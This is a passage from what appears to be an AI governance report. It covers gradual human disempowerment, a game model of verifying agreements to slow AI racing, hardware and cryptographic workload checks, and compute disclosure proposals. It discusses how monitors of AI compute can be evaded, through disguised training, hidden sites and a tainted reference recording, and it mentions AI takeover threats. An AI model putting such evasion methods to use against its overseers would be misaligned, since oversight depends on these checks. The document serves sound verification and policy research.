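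An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, makes a broader criticism of how governments and companies manage AI risk. It argues that each company tries to reduce the dangers of its own component, usually a model, and nobody checks whether these efforts add up to less harm. The essay compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The authorities concentrated on the broken levees in New Orleans and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and the new system did not address them.

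The essay also warns that risk management tends to suit the habits and expertise of the companies that do it. An AI developer has many people who can test a model but few who know how a housing office works, so its testing programme will probably focus on models, whether or not the harm arises there.

The essay recommends starting with the harm, mapping the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it, and only then choosing where to intervene. It applies this method to image-based sexual abuse, where it is fairly clear who has suffered harm. The method is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. The housing applicants in the example above may get better decisions than before, so a map of today's harms might not include their city.

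### Replies that question the risk

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In their scenarios, as he reads them, every feedback loop makes things worse. Companies automate, grow richer and gain the political power to automate more. He thinks the scenarios also need loops that push the other way, such as layoffs leading to strikes that slow automation, because without them people seem to watch their own decline passively.

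His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier groups.

These examples support his claim that people resist, but give less reason to think they would win. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The writers had bargaining power because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while employers and governments still depended on people.

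Jedlička thinks people's response to the AI they expect could become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. He calls that point the "social singularity". There are some signs that people are paying attention, though news coverage is far from a movement that could change what companies build. In October 2026 CBS News published Raviv (2026), *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, on gradual disempowerment. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, put this risk at the top of a list of concerns but told CBS that many people feel powerless, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

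This criticism is mostly about whether gradual disempowerment will happen, rather than about technical tools. But it suggests a use for tools that only reveal a risk, because people are more likely to resist a change they can see. Jedlička doesn't rule the scenario out. He thinks it could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts it, and he warns that past success in avoiding technological traps doesn't guarantee success against AI that is smarter than people.

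*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, disputes whether this is a separate risk. It argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power rather than everybody disempowered. If so, the tools could reach more of the risk, because auditors could look for misalignment in the models and regulators could watch who controls the most powerful systems. The post allows for one distinct version, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, though it treats this as only plausible.

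The boundary between gradual disempowerment and an AI takeover is also blurry. Replying to critics online, one of the paper's authors, from Kulveit and colleagues, said it hadn't explained how the two are related. This researcher thinks gradual disempowerment matters in good part because it makes a takeover more likely, much as racing does. A society that has already handed most of its decisions to AI would presumably find it harder to take them back from a hostile system.

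### Could AI systems or institutions correct the drift?

Another reply is that the pressure to delegate is real, but well-aligned AI will help people resist it. If AI systems are honest and do what people want, people can ask whether they are losing influence and what to do about it. Everybody could have an AI representative that reads proposed laws, negotiates contracts and detects changes that threaten its owner's interests. With such a representative, a person who can't follow a 2,000-page bill might have more political influence than she has today.

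Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A system bought by a ministry or an insurer will serve that organisation, and could be perfectly aligned even as ordinary people lose influence over it. In an interview recorded in August 2025, co-author David Duvenaud argued that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

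Advice also has to lead to action. If an AI adviser told a citizen that her government needed a major reform, she would still need millions of other voters to agree. AI could help them find each other and work out a common position, but it couldn't make the government listen if the government no longer needed them.

Technical tools matter more to this reply than to any of the others. A representative is worth having only if it works for the person it represents, and most people will probably get theirs from a large company with its own interests. Verification could show that the company is running the model it promised, and an audit could test whether the model favours the company's products or political aims. Identifiers and logs for AI agents could show whom a representative was acting for. Here the tools would directly protect a channel of human influence, although people without a good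 representative would still be at a disadvantage.

The last reply is that institutions adapt. Countries responded to industrialisation with labour laws, public schools and pensions, and they could respond to AI as well. Jedlička expects their responses to differ. He thinks the European Union's tradition of worker protection and social security may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party's power over the economy lets it control how companies deploy AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Variety would help, since countries could learn from one another's mistakes. But they would still compete, and a country that kept people in charge at a high cost might come under pressure to copy one that didn't.

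*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) raises the deeper problem that adaptation itself takes human judgement. It describes a scenario around 2049 in which AI systems allocate government resources and human deliberation looks slow and expensive. An institution that treats its own people as a bottleneck will sensibly try to remove them, and would then lose the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. This is a scenario, not a finding about real governments. Some institutions also keep slow procedures on purpose, as courts do when they hear both sides of a case.

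Whether institutions adapt in time also depends on what they can detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that human control over military AI could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have ceded their authority. It suggests following the same systems over many years and looking for trends, as forecasters do. It also says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Without one, an army could keep careful records for decades and not know which trends are signs of disempowerment.

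## Racing and checks on AI workloads

Racing is easier to define than gradual disempowerment. A developer that races has to train new models, and training the largest ones occupies thousands of chips. An agreement to slow down can state what those chips may do. If each side could check the other's workloads (the jobs that run on its AI chips), neither would have to trust the other to comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of international AI agreements can depend on whether the parties can verify them.

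How good the checks need to be depends on what each side gains by cheating. A small game makes this precise.

### A game in which cheating ends the agreement

In the earlier example of two developers, a regulator could fine the one that skipped testing. Rival states have no regulator above them, so the main thing a cheater has to fear is that the other side will start racing again. Suppose two developers in different countries have agreed to slow down, and each can either keep the agreement or secretly race. The made-up numbers are one developer's gain:

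| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

Without a check, both developers race, as in the testing example. Each gets 2, although each would prefer the 3 they could get if both slowed down.

Now suppose a verifier checks both of them. It has probability *p* of detecting a developer that cheats, and probability *f* of raising a false alarm when both are honest. Either kind of alarm ends the agreement, both developers go back to racing, and each gets 2. A developer that expects its rival to keep the agreement can then compare its options:

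- If it slows down, it gets 3, or 2 after a false alarm. On average that is 3(1 − *f*) + 2*f*, or 3 − *f*.
- If it cheats, it gets 4, or 2 after detection. On average that is 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*.

A developer does better by slowing down when 3 − *f* > 4 − 2*p*, or 2*p* − *f* > 1. The detection rate *p* has twice the weight of the false-alarm rate *f* because a cheater loses 2 points when caught, while an honest developer loses 1 point from a false alarm.

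A check with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 passes easily, since 2*p* − *f* is 1.7 and only needs to exceed 1. Slowing down brings 2.9 on average and cheating brings 2.2. If half of all computing happens in places the verifier doesn't know about, and cheating is equally likely to happen in either half, *p* falls to 0.45 and 2*p* − *f* falls to 0.8, which is too low. Cheating now brings 3.1, so the agreement fails, even though the check still works as well as before where the verifier can use it.

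This assumption is generous, because a determined cheater would put the forbidden work in the hidden half, and *p* would fall close to zero. Even if the assumption holds, *p* has to stay above 0.55 when *f* is 0.1. A check that catches 90 per cent of cheating where it operates would therefore have to cover more than 61 per cent of all computing.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses two terms from arms control to distinguish two tasks in checking AI workloads. Correctness means that the known chips are doing what their owner declared, and completeness means that the declaration leaves no chips out. Most methods engineers have built so far deal with correctness.

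### Declarations and repeated computation

A check usually starts with a declaration. The operator of a data centre states which models its chips are running or training, and on what data. A rival has little reason to believe this, but it gives a verifier something definite to test. (The next chapter covers what companies already disclose about their computing.)

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how the test could work. The operator keeps a full record of its workloads and gives the verifier a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it. Later the verifier picks some workloads at random, and the operator has to enter their records into a secure evaluation environment. The environment produces a report in a format both sides agreed on beforehand and reveals nothing else. Because the operator committed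 to its records before it knew which workloads the verifier would pick, it can't go back and correct only those records.

The main way to test a record is to repeat the computation and see whether the result matches. A verifier needs to repeat only a small share of the workloads. If 1 per cent of an operator's declared workloads are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whether the operator ran ten thousand workloads or ten billion. Small samples are poor at finding rarer cheating. If only one workload in 100,000 is false, the same sample has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a false one. But training a large model takes a lot of computing, so a cheater would probably have to falsify more than a few records.

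Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips don't always give the same answer twice. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions that one cause is adding the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly. A verifier that requires an exact match would accuse honest operators, but accepting small differences could let a cheater make some changes undetected. Roy Rinberg, then a Harvard researcher, showed the meeting a prototype that deals with this problem for models answering requests.

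*SciCheck* (2026) applies a similar approach to training. It uses statistical tests to judge whether a training record looks like one an honest developer would have produced, and spot checks to find fabricated parts. It sets targets for the maximum chance of rejecting honest work, which corresponds to *f* in the game, and the maximum chance of accepting dishonest work, which corresponds to 1 − *p*. A stricter test catches more cheats but rejects more honest records. The statistical part relies on measured error rates rather than a mathematical proof, so a verifier would want to know that the measurements hold for the kind of training it is checking.

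The game gives a rough idea of how strict to be. Because *p* has twice the weight of *f*, a stricter setting helps only if it raises *p* by more than half of what it adds to *f*. Going from *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.15 raises the result slightly, from 1.7 to 1.75. If *f* rises to 0.3 instead, the result falls to 1.6.

### Cryptographic proof and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof could make it unnecessary to repeat a computation to check it. The proof uses cryptography to let someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing the data behind it. A developer could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. The main drawback, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, is that producing such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model.

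In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the problem that users can't tell which model is answering them. A company that routes requests between models might secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the reply. With FlashProve, the provider first commits to a model and can then prove that each reply came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could become one of the tools for checking that developers comply with pacing requirements.

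The overhead of provable inference is much lower than it used to be, but still high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was ordinary software serving the same model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, or fragment of a word.

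On a single H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. The provider also has to commit to each model, which takes about 39 minutes, and each commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing it, so nobody is likely to prove every reply. But a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider had committed to all its replies. If it asked for one in every 1,000, the proofs would add about 7 to 9 per cent to the provider's computing. A company that wanted an agreement to work might accept that.

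Errors in the proof software could undermine all of this, so the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. One of the team's two verifiers is written in Lean and is a slow but reliable reference for the fast one. However, Pogorelec explains that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, and somebody has to compare them by hand.

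FlashProve can also support one of the rules that Lifland and colleagues suggest, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If a company had to register a commitment to each model when it finished training, the date of that commitment would show whether the model was old enough. A proof could then show that the registered model had done a given piece of work. But it couldn't show that no newer model was doing research on other chips, because a proof covers only the computation that the company chose to prove, and racing would take place in computation it didn't disclose.

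Confidential computing is a cheaper way of showing which model is running. Some modern chips can sign a statement that they have loaded a particular model and that nobody has altered the code. The checker has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, who control the keys. That may be fine for a bank that buys AI services, but in a check between countries, China might have to trust an American chip company, or the United States a Chinese one. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically can't handle the largest models at scale.

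### Sensors outside the machine

A sensor on a GPU's power cable doesn't depend on anything the chip reports about itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current a GPU draws reveals what kind of work it is doing. He measured the current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable without interrupting the current. The recording covers 23.4 hours in which the GPU was idle, trained a model or ran inference (using a finished model to answer requests).

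Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted work, idling and inference, and the model flags anything that differs from it. This approach doesn't need examples of forbidden training, which is useful because a verifier can't know in advance how a cheater would disguise forbidden training.

The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a chip that alternated between training and declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training.

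Although the sensors detected all 188 episodes, *p* could still be below 1. If the episodes were independent, the result is compatible with a miss rate of about 1.6 per cent. The false alarm is more of a problem. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if each of 10,000 chips in a data centre raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour. They could ignore most of these, since a large training run would set off many chips at once. A false alarm from one sensor also needn't end the agreement, because inspectors could repeat the computation before accusing anyone. So *f* in the game depends on the whole procedure, and a good second check can keep it low even if the sensors often raise false alarms.

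The monitor depends heavily on the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor treated idling as forbidden and raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Everybody would notice that failure and could fix it. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier makes the reference recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later, with no false alarms on honest work to reveal the problem.

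In the game, the loud failure pushes *f* towards 1, where slowing down can't be worthwhile even with perfect detection. The silent failure pushes *p* towards 0 while both sides still believe it is 0.9. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording or repeat the computation that supposedly took place during it. The sensor works without the operator's cooperation later on, but only if the initial recording is genuine.

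The experiment was also small. Kimpson recorded one GPU's current for less than a day, while developers train frontier models on thousands of chips at once. He chose the disguises beforehand, so he didn't test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

An earlier study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), gives a reason to worry about operators who adapt. It calculated the most hidden computation that a record of power use can't rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116 per cent, which is no useful limit. The study also found a specific work schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. When the verifier could repeat the declared work under the conditions it had observed, and the operator had the least freedom, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

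The two studies address different questions. Kimpson's monitor recognises kinds of work, and it did so very well against disguises he had thought of. Kimpson and colleagues examine how much computation could be taking place under the worst possible disguise, and power measurements alone reveal little about that. Their figures suggest that sensors work much better when combined with repeated computation. Even 5.9 per cent is a lot in a large data centre, equivalent to 5,900 chips out of 100,000.

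Sensors also give only a coarse picture of what a data centre is doing, which may satisfy a rival state's inspectors without revealing the design of a model. A developer that wants to protect its secrets might accept a sensor coil around a cable more readily than an inspector who can log in to its systems.

### The search for undeclared sites

All of these checks depend on the verifier knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an agreement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitored chips than on new or undeclared ones.

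The search for undeclared chips will probably fail first. Monitored chips are comparatively easy to control, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility if they can't settle their doubts any other way. New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them. But the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, which would allow smaller illicit sites that look more like ordinary buildings.

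Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so the 15 per cent isn't an estimate of what inspectors could achieve. In the game, a check that worked 90 per cent of the time on 78 per cent of the chips would have *p* = 0.7, which is enough. But inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing what it is used for, and a cheater would prefer chips without a known owner.

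Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites that use at least about 10 megawatts, roughly the power use of 10,000 H100 chips. Developers can split a training run among many smaller sites that periodically exchange updates, so no single site needs to be that large.

Parshall thinks electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. He starts from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would let owners keep clusters of fewer than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, without registering them. With cooling, a cluster of about that size would draw around 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. That would stand out in a home. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most businesses use much less electricity at night. In a measured sample of buildings that average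 more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent used electricity as steadily as an AI cluster.

Utilities already search for hidden electricity use in similar ways. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, about a seventh of what the small AI cluster would need. In British Columbia, BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms by comparing the power entering local lines with the power its meters recorded. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such farms at the peak, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The company eventually cut annual electricity theft by more than 80 per cent. However, BC Hydro was looking for unpaid electricity use, so its method might not find a covert data centre that paid its bills.

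A site that shares the meter of a much larger customer is harder to find, and Parshall concludes that somebody would have to inspect likely buildings in person. In many of his scenarios, the number of inspections is similar to the roughly 30,000 a year that the US workplace safety agency already carries out. Larger sites could be hidden in fewer places. A cheater using a single site would need about 20,000 H100s to train a model with 10^27 operations within two years, and only around fifty industrial sites in the country use enough power to mask that many.

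This makes the search look more feasible than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, at least for sites on the public grid. Parshall doesn't consider sites that generate their own power or the legal question of who may examine a business's electricity records. His figures come from an analysis of existing data, whereas a real search would need a government that wanted to find the sites, which might be the hardest condition to meet if the government itself was cheating.

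### Inference-only and training checks

A verifier's job is much easier if the agreement bans training altogether. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two approaches:

| | Inference-only checks | Training checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator may do | Run permitted models | Train within agreed limits |
| What the verifier has to establish | The monitored chips did nothing else | A training run followed the agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computing |
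| Possible methods | Repeated samples, zero-knowledge proofs, measures to account for undeclared computing | Repeated parts of the run, statistical tests of training records, proofs of the computing used |
| What it could support | A coordinated pause on training | A slower pace of training |

Inference-only checks also have commercial uses. A company might pay to know that its supplier is running the right model, and a developer might want to detect tampering by its own staff, so engineers can improve the tools before any government agrees to a pause. Few customers have a similar reason to pay for training checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, such as how much computing it used, as future research.

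A verifier could also try to prevent training instead of detecting it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version of a model before the operator could finish loading it. It also suggests reproducing so many of a data centre's outputs that almost no hidden information could leave with them. The essay guesses that any one of its measures would make training with current methods infeasible, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI greatly accelerated research. That exception matters because the *Pacing the Frontier* letter gives the prospect of AI automating research as the reason for wanting the tools.

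Lui doesn't object to inference-only checks, but she warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. She cites the *AI 2040* verification plan, which would begin with inference-only checks and introduce verified training later. The risk is that verified training arrives late. Developers earn money from new models, so a complete ban on training would cost them more the longer it lasted. A government under pressure from its companies might choose no limits if the only alternative was a complete ban.

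Inference-only checks also miss some of the work that drives racing, because an AI system that designs experiments or writes code for the next model is running inference. A data centre could pass every check while permitted models did months of research for use when training resumed. An agreement could restrict what the models may work on, but enforcing it would require someone to inspect the content of requests, which companies and their customers would object to much more than a coil around a cable.

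### How ready the tools are

Researchers have working prototypes of several of the methods, but haven't shown that the methods work together in a large data centre whose owner is trying to defeat them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, many of the approaches aren't yet ready to deploy at scale, although recent advances are making them technically feasible.

This doesn't rule out an agreement today. In his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, writes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let the data centres turn back on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It recommends on-site inspectors, like those at nuclear power plants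 and banks, who could question employees and examine the hardware, and argues that this would make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide.

Both views allow for an agreement that relies mostly on people, but they differ over how much developers would give up by complying. In the game, slowing down gives each developer a payoff of 3 because it can keep serving its customers. If the only reliable check were to switch everything off, that payoff might fall to 1.5, and both developers would prefer to race and get 2. Inspectors who walk around a rival's laboratory learn its secrets, which also lowers the value of the agreement. Better tools could therefore help even if they detected no more cheating than a team of inspectors, because developers would give up less by complying.

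*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that its measures might take around a year to implement. A government that waited for a crisis before ordering the equipment would have to spend that year either with its data centres switched off or with little idea of what its rivals were doing.

### What the parties have to bring themselves

The game assumed that both developers prefer slowing down together to racing, but a developer that expects to win may prefer to race. Suppose it values racing against its rival at 3.5 and slowing down together at 3. Even a perfect check, with *p* = 1 and *f* = 0, gives it no reason to slow down, because detection would at worst lead to the race it prefers. Better information about the dangers of racing might change its preference, but a sensor that identifies workloads doesn't provide that information.

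The parties also have to agree on limits. A ban on training needs a definition of training, which is difficult to write for reinforcement learning because the model produces huge numbers of practice answers, which is inference, before the developer uses them to change it. A cap on the amount of computing is easier to measure but becomes less effective as methods improve. Parshall's calculation for a treaty uses an estimate that algorithms would still become 50 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, after five years developers could use a fixed amount of computing to do what takes more than seven times as much today. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same protection, which would mean searching for smaller sites.

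Somebody then has to respond to a breach. In the game, both developers went back to racing at once. In practice, a monitor can raise an alarm within three seconds, but governments might need months to decide whether the alarm was real and what to do about it. By then, the cheater might have finished its model. Suppose its lead is valuable enough that it gets 3 instead of 2 when caught. With *p* = 0.9, cheating then brings 3.1 on average and slowing down brings 2.9, so the agreement fails even though the verifier catches nine cheaters out of ten. An honest developer that had dismantled its chips or lost its researchers also couldn't threaten to start racing again.

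Checks on workloads could constrain racing between American companies if Congress or a regulator set limits and punished breaches. Between the United States and China, the same checks would reveal racing but not constrain it until both governments had agreed on limits and on how to respond to breaches. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, suggest that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. They think arrangements acceptable to both countries will still need more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and the companies involved.

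## Compute accounting

The checks in the previous chapter test whether a company's statement about its chips is true, but someone first has to decide what the statement should contain. The older approach is to report one number for each model, a count of the operations used to train it, and laws in the European Union and California already use this count. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a much fuller account that would cover everything a company's chips do.

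### Counting training operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A simple rule gives a good estimate for large language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

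The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can dispute this, but otherwise must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The example model's training compute is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

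Neither law limits how much compute anybody may use for training. The thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, and a developer can meet those duties and keep racing.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so a regulator that wanted to cover only the most advanced models would have to keep raising the threshold. But better training methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it.

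A model's design also affects the compute estimate, because the rule counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. The model in Anthropic's FlashProve test has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. Training a model like that on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds, although it has as many parameters as the model in the first example.

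### What the count misses

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a 30-billion-parameter model. By the rule, training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of what the larger one took. The smaller model may have learned much of what the larger one could do, but its count doesn't include the operations used to train the larger one.

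Distillation matters for racing because it could help developers with few chips keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this possibility for Chinese companies and developers of open models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in the previous year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation can close part of that gap, a compute threshold will miss some of the models that put pressure on the leaders.

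The rule of six doesn't fit reinforcement learning, because the model may generate a great many practice answers for each adjustment to its weights. California's threshold includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but an outsider who knows only a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can no longer estimate the total and has to rely on the developer's records.

A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^13 operations for a 100-token answer. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it needs about 8 × 10^16. Its training compute is the same, although the second answer took about a thousand times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem.

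The count covers the training run that produced a model but leaves out the experiments that taught the developer how to train it. Those experiments are a large part of racing. A developer could postpone its next big training run for a year, keep looking for better methods, and then make a sudden leap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang" and adds that rivals could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

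### Disclosures of how companies use their computing

The AI Futures Project wants companies to account for their experiments as well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a four-step procedure: logging, classification, disclosure and an outside audit.

A company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would give the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), the chip type, the time and the user. Entries for research and development (R&D) would also include the code and datasets. Entries for customers' requests would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the exchange. In a sample log, one R&D job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

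The company would then convert these hours into a common unit, because a new chip can do much more in an hour than an old one. If a GB200 did 2.5 times the work of an H100, for instance, the sample job would count as 240,000 H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would also estimate how much of its computing capacity sat idle.

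The company would then publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, explaining its methods, estimating its error rate and listing any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing classified this way was in the wrong category, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a hundredth was, the chance would be 26 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the misclassification from the company's own description of the project.

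Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry penalties. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and that the disclosures later move into financial reports or become a separate legal requirement. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it before publication.

Their website shows how a disclosure might look before and after a company moved computing away from capabilities research. These are illustrations, and no company has reported these figures:

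| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company also trains on the exchange | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count exchanges that feed into training as capabilities work, so the total for capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees up, 32 go to customers. Safety and other non-capabilities research gains only 7 points, although its share nearly triples.

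Disclosures alone would only reveal how much of its computing a company puts into racing. A cap on the capabilities share would set a standard to check them against, and could constrain companies if somebody enforced it. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs disclosures of this kind. For example, a rule that companies must test a model before training it further does little if they can train an untested model on chips nobody is watching. In his account, auditors therefore have to check that a company's report is both correct and complete, as in the previous chapter. Sensors and cryptographic proofs could help them check that it is correct, but checking that it is complete still requires a full inventory of chips.

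### How much time a cap could buy

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

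The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies comply. It also depends on how much computing they would otherwise have put into capabilities, how fast their total computing grows and how much AI progress depends on experiments. None of these is certain. A company that cuts its research computing to a quarter won't necessarily slow to a quarter of its former speed, because it keeps the models it already has and can drop its least promising experiments first.

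Growth in total computing is a particular problem for a cap on the share used for capabilities work. Cutting that share from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold reduction. If the company doubled its total computing every year, it would be back to its original amount of capabilities computing in a little over two years without breaking the cap. It would still have less than without a cap, but the cap would need to tighten over time to hold capabilities computing constant.

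*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives another way to think about the effect by modeling the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete. In the model, this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth in computing. If computing grew half as fast, a length that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. The result depends on a contestable assumption about how computing drives algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out the runaway acceleration from better software alone that worries Larsen and Dean, so the model can't confirm their estimate. The paper also models slower growth, whereas a capped share means one large cut followed by renewed growth.

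Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing 36 improvements in training methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. He concluded that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much. He studied limits on the computing available to develop an innovation, not limits on a company's capabilities share, but his finding suggests that a company whose share was capped could still make some discoveries with little computing. He also found that the computing needed for the more demanding innovations had doubled each year, so a cap might slow innovation more in future than it would have in the past.

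### What a 6 per cent error would mean

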